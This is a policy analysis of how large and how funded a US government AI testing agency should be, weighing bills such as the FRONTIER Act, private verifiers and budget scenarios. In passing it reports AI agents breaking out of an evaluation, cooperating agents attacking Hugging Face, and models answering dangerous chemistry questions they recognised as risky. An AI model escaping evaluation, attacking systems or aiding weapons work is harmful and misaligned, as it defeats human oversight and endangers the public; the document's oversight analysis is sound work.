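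Governments also know things about weapons and cyber threats that companies can't lawfully learn. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026). IFP expects agencies such as the Department of Energy to help build the weapons tests, so that CAISSI needs fewer specialists of its own. That works only if the agencies lend their experts when a model arrives for testing. Coordination has been poor so far. IFP notes that weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still had no access to it.

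Secret knowledge has limited uses, however. A company can't easily fix a weakness if the government isn't allowed to describe it, and the public can't judge a test whose results are classified. Knowing how to build a nuclear weapon also doesn't help anyone predict that agents will break out of an evaluation, as they did in July.

Concentrating on a few severe risks would let a small team do thorough work. The Federation of American Scientists wants the enlarged centre it proposes to focus on large-scale risks. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human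 oversight, or evading control.

A narrow list of dangers is useful only if it includes the next serious one. An agency looking for large disasters could easily have overlooked the cooperating agents that attacked Hugging Face. The bill partly addresses this by requiring developers to report any loss of control within 72 hours, whether or not it causes great harm. A small agency would still need people free to follow up on those reports.

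Obernolte and Trahan's bill would also require large developers to supply evidence. They would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it, and normally send the government a summary of risks from internal use every three months. The companies would then pay most of the cost of producing the evidence.

Such a law would work only if government staff could understand the evidence and act on it. The bill's ordinary fines go up to $1 million per violation per day, about 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing each day in early 2026. A company in a close race might pay the fines rather than obey the law, although courts could also order it to comply.

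Gottheimer's own bill shows how a legal power can increase the need for staff. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review each model and could extend that by another 30. If it missed the deadline because it had too few staff, or for any other reason, the developer could release the model.

Private evaluators could do much of the routine work. Scale AI, which sells testing and so has an interest in the conclusion, argued in 2025 that building a government testing operation would be costly, slow and unlikely to meet demand. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, also argues that licensed private verifiers can change their methods as models change, whereas detailed technical standards written into law may go out of date. But governments need enough expertise to tell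 a good verifier from a lenient one, and verifiers have a reason to please the companies that pay them.

### The case for a much larger body

A government can usually check a claim that a model is dangerous with little effort, because the developer can give it a working attack to run. Checking a claim that a model is safe may take as much effort as the original test. IFP points out that evaluators have to experiment with scaffolds to find a model's highest ability, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it failed because of a flaw in the test. A reviewer who does less has to trust that the developer searched properly.

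The work may also become harder as models improve. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, says it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. If she is right, a team of fixed size will be able to check less each year unless AI agents make up the difference.

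The $84 million in IFP's plan may be too little if hard tests last only months. The plan assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major changes, so staff who build them can later move to running them. UK AISI's experience suggests that tests can become outdated much sooner. Its staff spent five months on the Zero Energy network, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it on every attempt in the first published results. If that is typical of hard tests, the cost of developing evaluations and standards, the largest item in IFP's plan at $24.6 million a year, won't fall after the first round of work.

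A small agency may also struggle in an emergency. According to IFP, the White House hurriedly set up a task force after the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. The Federation of American Scientists wants CAISI to have a separate emergency directorate that could warn the president and the National Security Council directly. A team of 25 could handle emergencies only by taking people off other tests, probably just when several companies were releasing similar models.

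Relying on developers' evidence can also lead to capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. An agency that can't run its own tests has to ask the company what a surprising result means, and will tend to accept the answer. This is a good reason for a government to keep its own testers, but not to match the companies. A much larger body would hire more people from the same few companies and need more access to their models. Legal rights to access and rules on publication would do more to prevent capture than another hundred staff.

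There is therefore a strong case for a body larger than CAISSI, which has 20 to 30 people, but little reason for it to repeat everything that companies do. A government needs enough capacity to search thoroughly for a few dangers, replace tests as they become less useful and respond to an emergency without stopping other work.

### Comparisons with other regulators

América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an AP story, compares AI testing with government crash tests, in which officials drive cars carrying dummies into walls, publish the data and set safety standards. The comparison supports targeted capacity, since an agency can run a useful crash test without matching a carmaker's engineering department. But AI testers often need a version that isn't for sale, whereas a government can buy the same car as the public. The result of an AI test also depends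 more on the tester's skill than a crash test's does, and a less skilled team may get a lower, falsely reassuring score.

The Federation of American Scientists compares possible new powers for CAISI with those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents and can compel people to hand over evidence. The comparison suits incidents like the Hugging Face attack. Investigators need records and witnesses more than a laboratory like the company's, and an agency with such powers would not have been limited to METR's six days on site. But a model's misbehaviour, unlike a plane crash, may appear only in company logs, so an AI investigator would depend on companies being required to report incidents. It would also arrive too late if the first serious incident were a catastrophe.

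According to the same memo, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant hurt the development of nuclear power. This precedent gives AI companies a commercial reason to support oversight, but it doesn't show how large the overseer should be.

Jay Clayton, who chairs the president's new Super Intelligence Force, has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Financial regulators rely heavily on companies' own records and on private auditors. But accountants have had decades to agree on how to measure profit, while two competent AI testers can still get very different scores from the same model. For now, a financial-style audit is better at showing whether a company followed its own safety procedures than whether those procedures are good enough.

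### What the proposals cost and what they buy

IFP's plan has two versions. The "limited" version, at $26 million a year, would pay for basic evaluations and standards. The "equipped" version, at $84 million, would cover all the centre's tasks under the administration's 2025 AI plan. In both, IFP adds 10 percent to staff costs for overheads, then sets contracts at 10 percent of the resulting total and computing at 8 percent. The table uses the same proportions to estimate how many people, including support staff, each of the congressional figures would pay for.

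| Proposal | Cost per year | Approximate result |
|---|---|---|
| House bill (H.R. 9363) | $20m | 44 posts, $1.4m for computing, a permanent legal basis |
| IFP, limited | $26m | 57 posts, $1.8m for computing |
| IFP, equipped | $84m | 185 posts, $5.7m for computing |
| Obernolte's preferred level | $100m | 220 posts, $6.8m for computing |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67m to $155m, plus $155m to $275m to set up | 80 to 150 technical staff, a highly secure facility, an emergency service |

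The Federation of American Scientists' plan funds fewer technical employees per dollar. If its low budget estimate goes with its low staffing estimate, and the high with the high, it costs between $840,000 and $1 million a year for each technical employee, because it also pays for security, support staff and a larger computing operation. The extra money is worthwhile only if developers agree, or the law compels them, to hand over the weights of their closed models, since the secure facility would otherwise have none. The memo suggests using Department of Energy laboratories at first, which would be a cheaper way to find out whether the government can get the weights.

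All the plans that follow IFP's proportions seem to budget too little for tokens. Testing ten models a year for four kinds of risk, with 100 million tokens per attempt, would cost about $8 million at a realistic price. Even the $100 million budget would include only $6.8 million for tokens. The agency would have to move money from salaries, test less thoroughly or accept credits from the companies.

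The figure in the House bill is low because of a procedural rule. Transformer reports that bills can't exceed a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which is currently $20 million for CAISSI. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. With the cap in place, extra money might not pay for as many testers as the table suggests.

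The bill would only authorize the money, and Congress would still have to provide it each year in a separate spending law. The president's request for fiscal 2027 was $27 million, close to the amount in IFP's limited plan, but officials prepared it before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Where the bills stand after the elections

In early December 2026, none of this extra money was close to reaching CAISSI. The $100 million figure came from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, which would have authorized that amount annually for three years (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). The two then split the draft into smaller bills. The House Science Committee approved its share over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11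 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December.

Very little time is left for that. Bills that don't reach the president by the end of the year have to start again when the new Congress meets in January, as Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026) explains. On 4 December, AP reported that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what a final AI law should contain.

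Congress also hasn't agreed on full-year spending for fiscal 2027. Shutt and Miranda expect another stopgap law to extend funding into next year (*GOP Congress faces funding deadline, farm bill by year’s end*). Stopgaps usually keep agencies at the previous year's rate, so CAISI will probably begin 2027 with funding of about $10 million a year.

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would reportedly add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Senator Mark Warner has a separate plan for NIST to lead in testing and verifying models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects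 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

President Trump could veto any of these bills, and he has resisted measures that might slow the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They may find it easier to put money for CAISSI into a large spending bill that the president needs to sign.

Compulsory audits may have better political prospects than a large testing agency. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates support audits. A company may prefer an auditor it can choose over a government laboratory, so its support doesn't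 show that audits would be as strict as government testing.

### Handing work to private evaluators

CAISSI's partnership with Scale AI is a small example of delegation. CAISSI chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale built DualChem, a benchmark of 600 questions about procedures that could be used for good or harm. Scale has run it on about 30 models. According to FedScoop, the models often recognized that a question could be dangerous but answered it anyway.

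Private companies can do this kind of work. Max Fenkell, who leads Scale's policy work, said the company could repeat it in any field the government chose, while the government would have to interpret the results and make policy. But the first benchmark came out 20 months after the two sides announced their partnership, which isn't much faster than a government team might have managed. Running a fixed set of questions is also easier to delegate than an open-ended search for new dangers.

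Scale also has a conflict of interest, because Meta, which develops advanced models, bought 49 percent of the company in June 2025. CAISI could reasonably use Scale to write chemistry questions, but asking it to judge models from Meta or its rivals would be much harder to defend.

The draft Great American AI Act would have made delegation mandatory. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have faced audits twice a year by private verifiers certified by CAISSI, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Transformer notes that the draft did not require companies to follow the auditors' recommendations.

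The FRONTIER Act would apply the requirement only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, who would have a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records. They would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time so the company couldn't soften it first. Each report would have to describe any limits on what the verifier could see.

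The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. If a model's protections prove inadequate, its verifier must lose its licence unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might work for years before anything exposed it. Probably only a handful of companies would be large enough to need a verifier, and losing one of them as a client could ruin a small verifier.

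Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, believes competition between verifiers will improve their methods. That is plausible if the government rewards good work, but otherwise verifiers may compete to please the companies they check. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists a yearly report by Congress's audit agency on whether verifiers are still independent, which would help detect this.

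Fathom also wants the government to be able to press companies to fix weaknesses earlier. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings.

State proposals use private evaluators in other ways. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. Developers would then have had a strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, another California bill introduced that year, would have set up a register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. The public could have used the register to identify auditors, but not to judge their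 quality.

Federal law might override such measures. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new requirements on independent audits for catastrophic risk. The summary lists Illinois's SB 315 and safety laws in California and New York as the kind of law the bill targets. Trahan's revised version would reportedly override only state laws less strict than the federal one.

The White House accord, which promises external auditors, is the weakest form of delegation. An independent committee will assess compliance and is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that finds an auditor too demanding can probably choose another.

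### The expertise that government has to keep

A government can't delegate the decision about how much risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act comes close to doing so. Under the Act, a model's protections are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and private verifiers assess whether developers meet that standard. A verifier can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but deciding what medical or economic benefits would justify that danger is a political judgment.

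The Under Secretary would also need staff who still test models themselves. Before issuing a licence, the office would have to find every part of a verifier's plan adequate, and it would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. Officials who had never tried to jailbreak a current model could not make either judgement well. The office's staff should regularly repeat a sample of the verifiers' tests, including some that found no danger.

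Emergencies require the same skills at short notice. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. If the Secretary restricted the model and the developer appealed, the government would have to justify the order at a hearing. It would need its own experts who had reproduced the result, and people with security clearances who could compare it with classified information about weapons or cyber threats.

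### How to spend $50 million

A budget of $50 million a year, midway between the House bill's figure and the equipped IFP plan, is large enough to allow real choices. The example below assumes that:

- a government post costs $350,000 a year, and a private tester costs $400,000 because the firm also needs a profit;
- developers release ten important models a year, four of them from one company;
- testing one model for four kinds of risk costs $800,000 in tokens, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt;
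- every developer provides pre-deployment access.

| | Try to match one developer | Targeted capacity | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government posts | 80 ($28m) | 80 ($28m) | 40 ($14m) |
| Tokens | $22m | $10m | $12m |
| Private testers | None | 20 ($8m) | 55 ($22m) |
| Classified work with other agencies | None | $4m | $2m |
| Models tested | 4 | 10 | 10 |

An agency that tried to match one developer could allow almost 700 million tokens per attempt, enough for very long hacking tasks. It would still have only 30 percent of the safety staff assumed for Anthropic, and it would test no other developer's models. It also couldn't store the weights securely, because the set-up cost given by the Federation of American Scientists would alone use up its whole budget for three to five and a half years.

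With targeted capacity, the agency would spend $8 million on tokens for the basic tests of all ten models and have $2 million left to repeat tests that gave surprising results. If one post in seven went to support staff, the agency would have about 69 technical experts. It could put 13 on each of the four risks and keep 17 to examine developers' evidence and investigate incidents.

Under delegation, the private testers would use $8 million of tokens to test all ten models, and government staff would use the other $4 million to repeat half of the work. Excluding the classified work, this plan would pay for 95 people, fewer than half of them government staff, compared with 100 people under targeted capacity. Delegation would suit a country that can't hire 80 experts quickly.

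The choice between matching and targeted capacity depends on how much detection the agency loses by spreading its work across more models. Suppose ten models are equally likely to be dangerous, and deep testing of four catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones among those four. Lighter testing of all ten would find as many dangerous models, on average, if it caught 36 percent of them. If the four belong to the leading company and are each three times as likely to be dangerous as the others, lighter testing has to catch 60 percent. Targeted capacity, which spreads lighter tests across all the models, is the better choice unless one developer is far ahead or the lighter tests are very poor.

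Token prices could change that. At $10 per million tokens, without discounts for text the model has already read, testing each model would cost $4 million instead of $800,000. The targeted agency could then test only two or three models within the same limit, while an agency concentrating on one developer could still test all four of that developer's models.

Delegation would look much better if developers had to pay the verifiers, as under the FRONTIER Act. The government would save $30 million ($22 million for private testers and $8 million for their tokens), and its own share would cost $20 million, the same as the budget in the House bill. With the savings, it could hire 57 more people and give them $10 million of tokens to run their own tests.
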